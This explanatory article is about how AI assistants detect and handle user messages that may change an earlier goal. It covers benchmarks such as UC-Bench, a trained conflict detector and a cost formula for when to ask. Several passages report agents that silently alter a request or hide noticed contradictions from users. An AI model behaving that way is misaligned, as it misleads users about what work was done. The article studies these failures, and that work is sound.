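# Asking or Assuming When a User May Have Changed Goals

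## The problem: a message that may or may not change the goal

People rarely tell an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude everything they want in their first message. Over a conversation that can go on for many messages, they add details as they think of them, and sometimes they change their minds. This is easy to handle when the user announces the change. It is harder when the user asks for something that fits badly with an earlier request and doesn't mention that request. The assistant then has to work out whether the user now wants something different, and whether to ask.

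*Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human–LLM Dialogue* (Wang, Zhu and Ning, 2026) gives the example of a family trip, slightly adapted here. A user wants a short, relaxing weekend away for their wife and children. The user asks the assistant to avoid crowded attractions and says that the family prefers quiet places where the children can enjoy themselves too. The assistant drafts an itinerary, and the user is pleased with it and asks the assistant to "also add" a wine-pairing dinner and a late-night jazz show.

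The user hasn't said what the children will do that evening. The children may no longer be coming, in which case most of the plan needs rethinking, because the petting zoo was included for them. The parents may want one evening alone and have a babysitter in mind, which would leave the daytime plan unchanged. Or the user may have forgotten that a late show doesn't suit small children. Then the whole plan stands, and the user would probably drop the jazz once someone pointed out the problem.

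The words "also add" suggest that the message simply extends the plan. Wang and colleagues, who built a benchmark of such conflicts, print two analyses of the message by a small language model. In one, the model takes the phrase literally and concludes that the user has withdrawn nothing and that suitable arrangements could make room for the evening. In the other, it infers that a wine dinner and a late show are for adults and concludes that they are incompatible with a plan made for a family. Wang and colleagues count the second analysis as correct. That establishes that the messages are in tension, but not what the user wants.

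### The standing goal

The standing goal is what the user has asked for so far and not withdrawn, together with its requirements. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) uses a similar term, "active intent", for the requirements that remain in effect. In its shopping example, a user asks for four bags, then suggests buying two instead. The total is $300 if the user decides against the change and $150 if the user goes ahead. The number two appears in the conversation either way, so an assistant cannot recover the standing goal by listing everything the user has mentioned.

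The user may also leave some requirements unstated. Wang and colleagues separate explicit constraints from implicit ones, which a reader infers from the task or from common sense. For example, someone who asks for help with an academic paper presumably wants it to sound formal. In the trip example, the user explicitly asks to avoid crowds, but the requirement that every activity suit the children is inferred. The jazz show conflicts with this inferred requirement. Because the user never stated it, it is hard to tell whether they have dropped it or never held it in quite that form.

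A message is a possible change of goal if a reader could reasonably think either that it changes the current goal or that it leaves the goal in place. The request for jazz qualifies. "The kids are staying with their grandmother, so add a jazz show" does not, because the user has said what changed. "The younger one is allergic to nuts" does not either, because it changes nothing in the plan. Context also matters, since there would be hardly any doubt about the jazz request if the user had mentioned earlier that the children are nineteen and twenty-two.

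### Four replies, and how each goes wrong

The assistant can ask the user a clarifying question about which reading they mean, such as "Is Saturday evening just for the two of you, or are the children coming along?" It can act on a stated assumption, adding the dinner and the show and noting that it has assumed a babysitter. It can also leave the doubt unmentioned and either act on the apparent new goal (silent adoption) or continue with the standing goal (silent retention).

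Other classifications are similar to this one. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts the replies of AI research agents into those that ask, those that state an assumption and proceed, and those that show no sign of having noticed a problem. An OpenAI rule for its models, reproduced in *SpecEval* (2025), lists asking, stating assumptions and guessing the most likely reading. Neither scheme separates silently keeping an earlier goal from silently adopting a new one. There is little reason to do so when a request is merely vague, but the difference matters when the user has already given a goal.

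A question can waste the user's time if the answer is obvious or would not change the plan. It can also be too vague to help. *ClarEval* (2026), a test of coding assistants, lists "generic querying" as a failure, with "Can you provide more details?" as an example. The user planning the trip might well answer that by naming a favourite wine. Sometimes the user has no answer to give. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) describes users who work out what they want during the conversation, such as someone who wants a pet but has not yet realised that they want a cat. Asking this person what type of pet they want does not help. The parents may likewise never have thought about a babysitter, and a draft that includes one could help them more than a question would.

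Stating an assumption and proceeding saves the user from waiting for the work while a question goes unanswered. But if the assumption is wrong, someone has to redo the work, and the user may easily miss it below two days of restaurants and opening hours. *ClarEval* counts "I will assume the data is sorted" as a failure because the assistant has invented a constraint instead of clarifying. That seems too harsh for a draft itinerary, where the user can correct a line about a babysitter in seconds, but about right if the assistant has already bought two non-refundable tickets.

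Silent adoption could mean replanning the whole weekend for two. More likely, the assistant adds the dinner and the show to Saturday night and leaves everything else alone, producing an itinerary that reads smoothly but leaves nobody looking after the children. If the parents have a babysitter, this is what they wanted. If they don't, nothing in the reply reveals the mistake. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) calls the equivalent in data science "unflagged misframing". One of its tasks originally asked for a prediction of a count in bike-sharing data. In the altered version, the count column has a neutral name, a plausible decoy column sits beside it, and the AI agent is told to predict "value". An agent that picks the decoy still trains a working model and submits a well-formed file, but it predicts the wrong quantity. The task has no earlier goal, but the mistake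 in the itinerary would be similarly hard to notice, at least until Saturday night.

With silent retention, the assistant keeps planning a family weekend and adds an early dinner at a place with a children's menu and an afternoon concert in the park. *AgentHabit* (2026), which classifies how AI agents handle everyday tasks, has a fitting category in which the agent "silently changes request", delivering a workable variant without identifying the incompatibility. A user who had forgotten about the children might be grateful for the result, though puzzled that the jazz was missing, but one who had booked a babysitter will conclude that the assistant did not read the message.

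### How this differs from a missing detail

Many requests are unclear only because a detail is missing. The user planning the trip may not have given a budget, for example, and learning it would tell the assistant more about the goal without changing the goal. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) distinguishes this from a change of goal. It describes what a user wants at a given turn by a task *f*, a set of details *C* that fill in the task, and the part of *C* that the user has revealed so far. The goal changes when *f* or *C* changes. Suppose a user asks for a good restaurant in New York and then mentions being vegan. The user was vegan all along, so *f* and *C* stay the same and only the revealed part grows. If the user then replaces New York with Brooklyn, a value in *C* changes. If the user moves on from finding a restaurant to booking a table, *f*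 changes.

The jazz message is ambiguous. The parents may have planned an evening alone from the start and never thought to say so, in which case the message reveals part of the existing goal. Or the children may have just dropped out, in which case the goal has changed. The two problems also overlap. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a user communicates a change only in part, the assistant is immediately short of information again. If the children stay at home, for example, the assistant doesn't know whether the parents still want quiet places or wanted them only for the children's sake.

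*ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) treats both problems within one scheme. It describes a request as a set of slots, such as destination, budget and time, each of which is "unfilled", "filled" or in "conflict". An ideal assistant keeps asking until every required slot is filled and no slot is in conflict. A missing budget is an unfilled slot. "Who is coming on Saturday night" would presumably be a filled slot that a later message has put in conflict.

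In practice, a slot in conflict differs from an unfilled one because it already holds an answer from the earlier goal, which the assistant can silently keep using. When a slot is unfilled, the assistant has nothing to fall back on, so it has to ask, guess or leave the matter open.

A wrong guess about the goal may also affect finished work. When a budget is missing at the start of a conversation, the work usually hasn't begun. By the time the jazz request arrives, the itinerary exists, and an assistant with access to booking sites may have reserved a family room. The assistant could throw away a plan the user liked by wrongly dropping the standing goal, or keep adding to a plan the user has abandoned by wrongly keeping that goal.

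Users may also not notice that their message is unclear. Someone who has booked a babysitter may see nothing unclear in their message about a late show, because they read it with the babysitter in mind. People who know what a remark was meant to convey tend to assume that the listener understands it too, which psychologists call the illusory transparency of intention. Petrasch and Jucks (2026), in *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, examined whether people make the same assumption about chatbots. They showed 327 students scenes in which someone thanks a chatbot for directions or similar help. Sometimes the help had been useless, which made the thanks sarcastic, but only the speaker and the students knew that. The students still tended to expect the chatbot to catch the sarcasm. This evidence is indirect, since the study was about sarcasm rather than travel plans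 and the students were judging other people's remarks. Still, it suggests that an assistant should not count on users to notice when they have left something out. When they leave out a change of goal, the assistant's understanding of what they want becomes, in the words of Zhang and colleagues, "silently stale".

### Asking too much and asking too little

Over-asking means asking a question when the answer isn't worth the burden on the user, and under-asking means acting without asking a question that would have been worth it. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) describes this burden as the user's time and effort, and treats a question as justified when the answer would meaningfully change what the assistant does next. If the user had written that a babysitter was coming on Saturday, asking whether the children will be at the jazz show would be over-asking. If the user hasn't mentioned a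 babysitter, buying tickets without asking whether the children are coming is under-asking.

Both definitions depend on whether a question was worth asking, not on whether the request was ambiguous. An ambiguous message may not warrant a question if every reading leads to the same next step or a wrong guess is trivial to undo. Stating an assumption can also be under-asking if the stakes were high enough that the assistant should have waited for an answer.

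### Benchmarks and simulated users

Researchers use benchmarks to measure how assistants handle such cases. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon of interest. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer matches exactly. For possible changes of goal, the task might be to reply to a few hundred conversations like the one about the trip, and the metric might be how often the assistant asks. The score is only a proxy for the phenomenon, since an assistant that asked a question after every message would score perfectly but be too annoying to use.

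For that reason, benchmarks in this area usually need both clear and ambiguous requests. They approximate over-asking by counting questions about requests labelled clear, and under-asking by counting direct answers to requests labelled ambiguous. Luo and colleagues label each turn of a conversation with a reference action, "Clarify" or "Answer", and count each departure from it as over-asking or under-asking. Stoisser and colleagues write a complete and an ambiguous version of each task and compare how often the agent asks about each.

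Labels like these provide little information about the downsides of asking a question. Stoisser and colleagues partly address this by keeping an ambiguous version only if resolving the ambiguity would change a choice that a competent person has to make. But a scheme with two actions has no separate category for an assistant that adds the jazz show and mentions the babysitter.

A benchmark that lets the assistant ask questions also needs a way to answer them, and a fixed transcript can't respond to a new question. Most such benchmarks therefore use a user simulator, a program that plays the user and holds the goal the assistant has to discover. According to *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), early simulators followed hand-written rules, with a goal and an agenda of things still to say, while most recent ones are language models instructed to act as a user. In the trip example, the simulator might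 be told that the grandparents are taking the children on Saturday night, and to reveal this only if the assistant asks.

Simulated users differ a lot in how they answer questions. The one in *When to Ask, When to Answer* follows a script and returns the correct value of whatever attribute the assistant asks about. Stoisser and colleagues allow one question of under 50 words, which a language model answers truthfully and literally. Luo and colleagues include simulated users who are vague, drift off the subject, contradict themselves, get facts wrong or refuse to answer.

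Simulated users are attractive because, as Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) note in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, recruiting real people for every test is expensive and makes comparisons hard to repeat. They also list ways a simulator can misrepresent the person it stands for, such as giving information away too early, losing a requirement or approving broken work. Any of these could spoil a test built on the family trip. If the simulated parent mentions the grandparents in the opening message, the assistant has no uncertainty to notice. If it approves whatever itinerary it gets, an assistant that adopts a new goal without asking will appear to have succeeded. A simulator with a goal fixed in advance also always has an answer, whereas real parents may not yet have decided what to do with the children on Saturday night.

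## Recognising a possible change of goal

An assistant has to notice that a message leaves the user's goal unclear before it can choose between asking and assuming. Wang and colleagues break this task into steps for a small language model that reads each new message before the assistant replies. In an example adapted from one of theirs, a user asks for a leaflet about a school reading programme, written for parents in plain language. After reading a draft, the user writes, "Please add the quantitative indicators and the research hypotheses."

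1. Identify the active task. Here it is revising the leaflet. If the user had earlier asked for a French translation of an unrelated email, that task is finished and the requirement to write in French no longer applies.
2. List the requirements of the active task, both explicit and implied. The user said that the leaflet is for parents and should use plain language. It follows that someone with no training in statistics should be able to read all of it.
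3. List the requirements of the new message in the same way. It explicitly asks for indicators and hypotheses, which implies a reader who knows how to use them, such as an expert reviewer.
4. Test whether the two lists are compatible. A text for expert reviewers fits badly with a leaflet for parents.
5. Label the message.

Step 4 takes the most judgement because few requirements are strictly impossible to combine. For example, a patient writer could explain a research hypothesis to any parent. The test is whether people would ordinarily want both things in the same piece of work, and careful readers sometimes disagree about that. When Wang and colleagues had pairs of annotators label messages independently, their agreement ranged from 0.69 to 0.87 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

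Their benchmark, UC-Bench, has three labels for step 5. "Normal dialogue" means the message is consistent with every requirement still in force. The user may be continuing the task, adding a compatible detail or starting a new task that does not affect the old requirements. "Explicit revision" means the user openly updates, replaces or negates an earlier requirement of the same task. "Implicit conflict" means the user adds a requirement that conflicts with one still in force, without openly revising anything, so a reader has to infer the conflict from the goal, the context or common sense. The message about the leaflet is an implicit conflict.

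A user can explicitly revise a requirement just by naming an incompatible value, without words like "change it to". For example, "make it twelve pages" after "keep it to two pages" counts as an explicit revision. When Wang and colleagues generate training data, they treat a clash between two explicit requirements as a revision, and a clash involving at least one implied requirement as an implicit conflict, provided that the message contains no sign of a revision. This rule is convenient and probably right most of the time, but it doesn't account for a user who has forgotten the two-page limit.

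The requirements in step 2 may also come from outside the conversation, if the assistant has access to a calendar or to stored facts about the user. *PACE* (Kim, Jang and Kim, 2026) presents 3,249 requests that are difficult because of such facts. Each case depends on about four facts on average, which the assistant has to find among roughly 2,000. In one case, a user asks the assistant to register them for an exam at 19:00. The stored facts show that the user's workshop ends at 18:10, that they must collect their identity documents from a hotel by 18:30, and that the exam centre is 45 minutes away. The request conflicts with the user's schedule, but nothing suggests that their goal has changed. The user presumably still wants to take the exam and has overlooked the conflict, so "Do you still want to take the exam?" would be the wrong question.

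### Side questions and new tasks

"Normal dialogue" covers messages that need different handling. If the user with the leaflet asks what "phonics" means, the assistant should answer briefly without changing the leaflet. If the user asks for a speech for the school assembly, the assistant has a new task, although neither message conflicts with anything earlier in the conversation.

*Apodex 1.1* (2026), a technical report on a system of AI agents for long pieces of research and office work, has a finer division. Users can send messages while the agents are working, and the Apodex team trained the system on many kinds of them:

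- clarified requirements and corrected facts
- changed priorities, methods or hypotheses
- new files or evidence
- limits on sources, tools, budget or time
- preferences about format or language
- commands to pause, resume or cancel
- questions about progress, and unrelated side questions

The system's response depends on whether the message materially changes the objective, the required deliverables or the conditions for accepting them. If it does, the system starts what the Apodex team call a new task contract and keeps any earlier work that is still valid. If it doesn't, the system updates the affected parts of its plan, discards work that depended on the old version and continues. If the user asks about progress, the system answers briefly while the work goes on.

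This catches changes that a compatibility test misses, such as the move from finding a restaurant to booking a table. Tack and colleagues point out that values shared by the two tasks still carry over, so an assistant that cleared its list of requirements at every new task would forget that the user is vegan. Format preferences are harder to classify, because asking for a leaflet in a larger font keeps the same deliverable, while asking for a slide deck instead replaces it.

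Models can mishandle even messages that change nothing. *IHBench* (Salimi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents that lead callers through fixed procedures such as an insurance claim. Callers interrupt to add a detail, hurry the agent, correct something, change the topic, object, or just say "mm-hm". After an "mm-hm", the agent should continue its sentence from where it stopped. OpenAI's audio models did so in 7% to 31% of cases, Google's Gemini 2.5 models in 62% to 68%, and the newer Gemini 3 models in only 13% to 32%. The standard is strict, since even acknowledging the "mm-hm" counts as a failure, but some agents started over or jumped to a different stage of the procedure. After a change of topic, the agent should deal with the new request and then return to the procedure. That rule suits an insurance claim better than an open conversation, where the user may not want to return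 to the earlier task.

Users can sometimes indicate for themselves that a question is separate from their current goal. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, the command "/btw" lets a user ask a side question without adding it to the conversation. If the user remembers to use it, the assistant doesn't have to infer whether the goal has changed.

New tasks are common, though estimates vary widely. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected conversations from 1,058 people and classed 12.5% of user messages as completely new requests, or about 17% of the messages that follow an opening request. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports 36.4% of follow-up messages in real conversations. For WildChat, a large public collection of chats with ChatGPT, the share is about 55%, calculated from figures in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025). The estimates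 differ partly because the definitions differ. The WildChat count, for example, includes a second translation request on the same theme and a real question that follows "hi". Even at the lowest estimate, an assistant that never treats a task as finished will often compare a new message with requirements that no longer apply.

### What UC-Bench contains

UC-Bench has 300 conversations, each ending in a message labelled by a human. Of these messages, 127 are implicit conflicts, 86 are explicit revisions and 87 are normal dialogue. English is used in 197 conversations and Chinese in the other 103. The conversations have about three turns on average and ten at most. Equal numbers come from WildChat, LMSYS and ShareGPT, which are collections of real chats. The WildChat subset has 60 implicit conflicts and 20 messages with each of the other labels, while the other two subsets are almost evenly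 split among the three labels.

The WildChat subset adds invented implicit conflicts to real conversation histories. Wang and colleagues narrowed 4,000 WildChat conversations down to the 152 that looked most suitable, in areas such as writing, coding and planning. Two annotators examined the last user message in each. Most were normal dialogue, a few were explicit revisions, and the annotators could not reliably identify a single implicit conflict. They therefore kept the histories and wrote an extra user message for each conversation they chose to alter. Three reviewers checked whether each message was natural and fitted its label, and two of them had to approve it. Wang and colleagues built the other two subsets the same way.

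Finding no implicit conflicts in 152 conversations suggests that clear cases are uncommon, at least in the final messages of ordinary chats, but it doesn't show that implicit conflicts never occur. If 1% of such messages were conflicts, a sample of that size would still contain none about one time in five. The annotators also couldn't ask the users, who might have known of conflicts that the text doesn't reveal.

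### How often models notice

Wang and colleagues tested 16 models on the WildChat subset in two ways. In the first, they gave each model the 60 implicit conflicts with no special instructions, and another language model judged whether each reply recognised the conflict. On average, 19.79% of replies did. The best models, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.7 Max, each recognised 19 of the 60 conflicts (31.67%).

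The models also had to assign one of the three labels to each of the 100 conversations in the subset. On average, they correctly labelled 25% of the implicit conflicts (recall). Kimi K2.6 did best, with 32 of 60 (53.33%). The tests included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which have both since been succeeded by newer models, so the scores may not hold for the newest models.

Asking directly raised some models' scores and lowered others'. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 28% to 40%, while GPT-5.5 fell from 30% to 12%. GPT-5.5 is unlikely to have missed conflicts that it mentioned in its own replies, but it may not have counted them as conflicts under the prompt's definitions. Across the 16 models, the two scores correlated at 0.72, so they measure related but different things.

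The score for unprompted replies counts silent adoption and silent retention alike as failures, so it doesn't show which goal the models followed.

### Why models read conflicts as continuations

The most common error was labelling an implicit conflict as normal dialogue. That label is a sensible default. A message that begins "please add" usually does add to the task, and in the conversations that Jin and colleagues collected, about three quarters of the messages after the opening request extended or built on the existing task.

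To find out where the models went wrong, Wang and colleagues compared each model's reasoning with the reason annotators had recorded for each conflict. A model often chose "normal dialogue" when its reasoning missed the incompatibility, and was more likely to choose the right label when its reasoning included it. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, sometimes identified the incompatibility but still chose the wrong label, much as it did with the family trip.

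Models do much better when both requirements are explicit. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues) tested models on single instructions containing contradictions, such as a request for an email with exactly five sentences and at least ten. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 87.3% on F1, a measure that combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, compared with 49.4% for random guessing. But the comparison with UC-Bench isn't quite fair, because ConInstruct's annotators revised any pair whose conflict was debatable, such as a limit of 150 to 200 words alongside a request to "be brief". UC-Bench largely tests incompatibilities that a reader has to infer.

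Even when models can detect a contradiction, they often don't mention it. When He and colleagues simply gave the contradictory instructions to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the best model in the test, it alerted the user in 45% of cases. GPT-4o replied without mentioning the problem in 97.5% of cases where the instruction contained one or two contradictions. Better detection would therefore not be enough unless the assistant also acted on what it detected.

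Forgetting doesn't seem to be the main cause. *Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?* (Han, 2025) found that GPT-4o could often repeat an earlier instruction word for word. But models still struggled when an earlier instruction limited how they should carry out a later one, such as when a user asked them to keep something secret and later asked for help with an email.

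Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, looked for an explanation in the internal activity of two models. Their questions contain a hidden requirement. For example, when a user asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict from this activity whether the hidden requirement applied. The classifiers were right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88% for GPT-OSS-20B, so the information was present in both models.

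They then recorded the model's internal activity on a version of the question that stated the requirement explicitly, and copied that activity into the model as it processed the original question. This pushed Qwen3-14B strongly towards the correct answer but had almost no effect on GPT-OSS-20B. So, at least in GPT-OSS-20B, a requirement can be present internally and have little influence on the answer. These were single questions with two possible answers, so the same mechanism may not explain the errors on UC-Bench, but it would be consistent with a model mentioning the children and then ignoring them.

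### Training a detector

Wang and colleagues trained a small model specifically to label messages. They had no natural conflicts to train it on, so they developed SynUC, a method that uses a language model to generate conflicts from WildChat conversations.

For an implicit conflict, SynUC starts by listing the requirements of the active task, as in steps 1 and 2 above. It selects one requirement and a way to change it, using a framework by the linguistic anthropologist Dell Hymes that divides communication into eight aspects, including the participants, purpose, tone and genre. In the leaflet example, the participants change because the readers are now experts instead of parents. SynUC then creates a requirement that is incompatible with the old one and writes a natural message that implies it without stating it. For each aspect, it also keeps up to three successful attempts and three failed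 ones to guide later attempts.

Explicit revisions work similarly, except that the message states the new requirement openly. For normal dialogue, SynUC uses the conversation's real last message.

The language model then checks each example in two stages. It first confirms that the old and new requirements have the labelled relationship and that the message conveys it. It then extracts the requirements again from the finished message and compares them with the full list for the conversation. SynUC produced 3,192 examples from 2,000 conversations, and 2,487 of them passed the checks and met a confidence threshold. Two human reviewers independently labelled a sample of 100 examples. One agreed with SynUC on 93 and the other on 95.

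These checks matter more than any other part of the method. When Wang and colleagues replaced them with a single check of the finished conversation, the trained detector's recall for implicit conflicts fell from 84.09% to 24.41%. This is probably because a model given only the finished conversation makes the usual mistake of treating a subtle conflict as a continuation. The conflict is much easier to detect when the model is also given the two requirements that should clash.

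The detector is Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model small enough to train on a single graphics card. Wang and colleagues first trained it on worked examples that follow the five steps, then used reinforcement learning. They rewarded it for giving the correct label and format and, when both were right, for naming the two requirements that clashed. Its recall on the whole of UC-Bench rose from 12.60% to 84.09%, compared with 43.31% for Claude Opus 4.8.

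That is a large improvement, but some of it probably comes from learning how Wang and colleagues distinguish a conflict from a natural addition. The detector learned from more than 2,000 examples built on the benchmark's definitions, while Claude had only a prompt. The result therefore doesn't mean that the small model understands users better than Claude does. An assistant whose users distinguish conflicts from additions differently would need different examples.

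### False alarms

A detector can achieve high recall by calling every message a conflict, so its errors on other messages matter too. For the WildChat subset, Wang and colleagues print confusion matrices, which break down a model's errors by true and predicted label, for four models that lack the special training. For the trained detector, the average recall gives an upper limit on false alarms. Its mean recall is 80.66% over the three labels and its recall for implicit conflicts is 84.09%, so the mean for the other two labels must be about 79%. The detector therefore mislabels roughly 21% of messages that contain no implicit conflict. Some of those errors confuse a revision with normal dialogue, so the false alarm rate is at most about 21%.

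The same arithmetic gives these figures for other models on the full benchmark:

| Model | Implicit conflicts found | Other messages labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, no special training | 12.6% | 75.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.0% | 84.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3% | 80.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 55.1% | 83.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained on data in the style of Han's benchmark | 82.7% | 61.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained on SynUC data | 84.1% | 78.9% |

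The two trained detectors find almost the same share of conflicts, but the one trained on data in the style of Han's benchmark mislabels nearly twice as many of the other messages, which recall doesn't measure. SynUC's advantage is that it raises recall without making the detector worse on those other messages. A 21% false alarm rate is tolerable only on a benchmark where conflicts are common. Conflicts seem to be rare in ordinary chats, where a rate anywhere near 21% would make most alarms false.

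Telling a model to think harder about implied requirements can make its answers worse. Li and colleagues paired each of their questions with a version in which the hidden requirement no longer applied. Seven of their 14 models already tended to answer as if it still did. Prompting models to list the preconditions of an action or break the goal into parts raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points on average where the requirement applied, but lowered it by about 40 where it didn't. Models prompted to look for a requirement tended to find one and answer as if it applied. Step 2 of the detection procedure carries the same risk, because a model that lists enough implied requirements will eventually find one that the new message violates.

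### What a conflict label establishes

As with the family trip, a correct label of "implicit conflict" gives the assistant a reason for doubt, but the assistant can't tell from the label whether the user's goal has changed.

UC-Bench can't settle that question because there is no user to ask. Annotators, rather than the people who started the WildChat conversations, wrote the conflicting messages, with instructions to preserve the original task goal and add only the smallest change that would create the conflict. They recorded which requirements clashed, but had no reason to record what the imaginary user wanted instead. The user with the leaflet might now be writing for a funder, or might only want a technical box at the back for the head teacher. A new audience would mean rewriting the leaflet, while a technical box would leave most of it unchanged, but the label is the same in both cases.

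The text of a conversation often doesn't show whether the user's goal has changed. Jin and colleagues asked people to note privately why they sent each message to a chatbot, and found that leading models had difficulty inferring those reasons from the conversation. One user's request for help preparing for a trip looked like an ordinary travel question, but the user's notes revealed the worries of someone with little experience of international travel. The notes weren't specifically about changes of goal, and people may not report their own reasons perfectly. Still, if models struggle to infer why someone asked for a travel checklist, they will probably have the same difficulty with a request for research hypotheses.

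The label also doesn't show whether the user would welcome a question. Wang and colleagues recommend clarification "when necessary", but their tests measure only whether a model recognises the conflict. Kim and colleagues warn that refusing reasonable requests forces the user into needless follow-up. Their dataset includes requests with no conflict so that a model can't do well by objecting to everything.

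The opposite label, "normal dialogue", needs the same caution because it means that the requirements are compatible, which they can be even when the goal has changed. Suppose the parents planning the family trip ask for a list of schools and estate agents near the petting zoo. The request doesn't conflict with a quiet weekend, but they may now be thinking of moving there, in which case they would want a different itinerary.

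An assistant can do more with a conflict if it knows which requirements clash and where each came from. SynUC's detector reports both, along with whether the user stated each requirement or the detector inferred it. That distinction affects how much weight the conflict deserves. In the leaflet example, the user said the leaflet was for parents, but the detector inferred that research hypotheses are for experts, and the user may not agree. In the family trip example, the detector inferred both requirements, so either could be wrong.

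## Calculating whether a question is worth asking

Whether an assistant should ask about a possible change of goal depends on how likely the change is, how much harm a wrong guess would do, and how much trouble the question would cause. The simplest calculation compares silently adopting the new goal, silently keeping the old one, and asking. (A stated assumption is a fourth option, with losses of its own.)

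Let *p* be the probability that the goal has changed. Adopting a change that didn't happen causes a loss of *A*, and keeping a goal that the user has dropped causes a loss of *K*. Asking costs *c*, which covers the user's effort and the delay. Suppose for now that the user always answers correctly and that a correct guess costs nothing. The expected losses are then:

- (1 − *p*)*A* for adopting the new goal
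- *pK* for keeping the old goal
- *c* for asking

The assistant should ask when *c* is the smallest of the three. Asking beats keeping when *p* is greater than *c*/*K*, and it beats adopting when *p* is less than 1 − *c*/*A*. So a question is worthwhile when

*c*/*K* < *p* < 1 − *c*/*A*

The assistant should keep the old goal if the probability of a change is below this range, and act on the change if the probability is above it.

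If *c*/*K* + *c*/*A* is 1 or more, the lower limit is at or above the upper one, so no value of *p* justifies a question. As *p* rises, the expected loss from keeping rises and the expected loss from adopting falls. The two are equal when *p* is *A*/(*A* + *K*), where each is *AK*/(*A* + *K*). This is the highest expected loss the assistant can face if it always picks the better silent option, so a question is never worth asking when *c* is at least that large.

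### The family trip with invented numbers

Suppose the parents on the family trip may now want Saturday night to themselves. If the assistant assumes they do, it buys two non-refundable tickets to the jazz show. If it assumes the plan hasn't changed, it books an early dinner for the whole family, and parents who have arranged a babysitter lose their evening out.

Suppose, using invented values, that the bother of answering one question is *c* = 1, wasted tickets are ten times as bad (*A* = 10), a lost evening is six times as bad (*K* = 6), and *p* is 0.4. The expected loss is then 0.6 × 10 = 6 for adopting, 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 for keeping, and 1 for asking. The assistant should ask, as it should for any *p* between about 0.17 and 0.9.

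Now suppose the assistant is only drafting an itinerary, which the user can correct with a short message. Let *A* and *K* both be 1.5. The assistant should keep the old goal, because doing so loses only 0.6. Since *c*/*K* + *c*/*A* is 1.33, no value of *p* would justify a question.

| Situation | *p* | Adopt | Keep | Ask | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying tickets | 0.4 | 6 | 2.4 | 1 | Ask |
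| Buying tickets, change unlikely | 0.1 | 9 | 0.6 | 1 | Keep |
| Buying tickets, change almost certain | 0.95 | 0.5 | 5.7 | 1 | Adopt |
| Editing a draft | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 | Keep |

A mistake in a draft does little harm partly because the user's correction gives the assistant the information it would have asked for. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, tested this with a system called REVOIR, which compares the estimated values of asking and acting. Their question-answering test had one version in which the assistant's first answer ended the conversation and another in which a simulated user could correct it. With a small Llama model, REVOIR asked fewer questions when corrections were possible, and needed fewer questions and corrections combined. The other methods didn't adapt this way.

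The assistant may also find an action that suits every reading of the request, such as listing evening plans both with and without the children. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Ask, Relax, or Act?* that an assistant should act without asking when one acceptable action fits everything the user might want. They gave models matched pairs of requests that differed in whether the assistant needed to intervene. The models often recognised that a request needed a question, but they also tended to intervene when an acceptable action was already available.

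### When the answer may be wrong or vague

Users misread questions, answer in haste or change their minds again. Suppose that the answer is wrong with probability *e*, whichever goal the user has, and that the assistant acts on it. The expected loss from asking is then

*c* + *e*[(1 − *p*)*A* + *pK*]

For the tickets, the expected loss from asking is 1 + 8.4*e*, where *e* is the probability that the answer is wrong. If one answer in ten is wrong, asking loses 1.84, still less than the 2.4 lost by keeping the old goal. If more than one in six is wrong, the assistant should skip the question and keep planning for the family.

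*CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) proves a version of this rule for assistants that store long-term notes about their users. It assigns both mistakes a loss of 1. The assistant should then ask when the chance of error under the better option without asking exceeds *c* + *e*, which matches the formula above when *A* and *K* are both 1. The paper notes that the proof assumes a level of accuracy for answers and doesn't show how accurate real answers are.

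Wrong answers may also favor one option. A user in a hurry might say "yes" to anything. Suppose 30% of users who should say "no" say "yes" instead. If the assistant asks, "Is Saturday night just for the two of you?", a careless "yes" leads it to buy tickets that the family can't use, and asking loses 2.8, more than not asking would. If it asks, "Are the children coming on Saturday night?", a careless "yes" leads only to an unwanted family dinner, and asking loses 1.72, less than not asking would.

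A vague answer does less harm than a wrong one because the assistant can still act as it would have without asking. If the user says "whatever you think" with probability *v*, and the assistant then takes its better silent option, the expected loss from asking is *c* plus *v* times the loss from that option. For the tickets, this is 1 + 2.4*v*. Asking would be worthwhile even if half the answers were useless, since the expected loss would be 2.2, compared with 2.4 for not asking. An assistant should therefore worry more about questions that users may misunderstand than about questions they may answer vaguely.

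### Where the rule comes from

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Eric Horvitz, 1999) describes a similar calculation for LookOut, a program that worked with Microsoft Outlook. LookOut read each email the user opened and estimated the probability that the user would want to check a calendar or make an appointment. Its classifier initially learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. LookOut then used the probability to decide whether to do nothing, ask the user, or fill in an appointment for the user to review.

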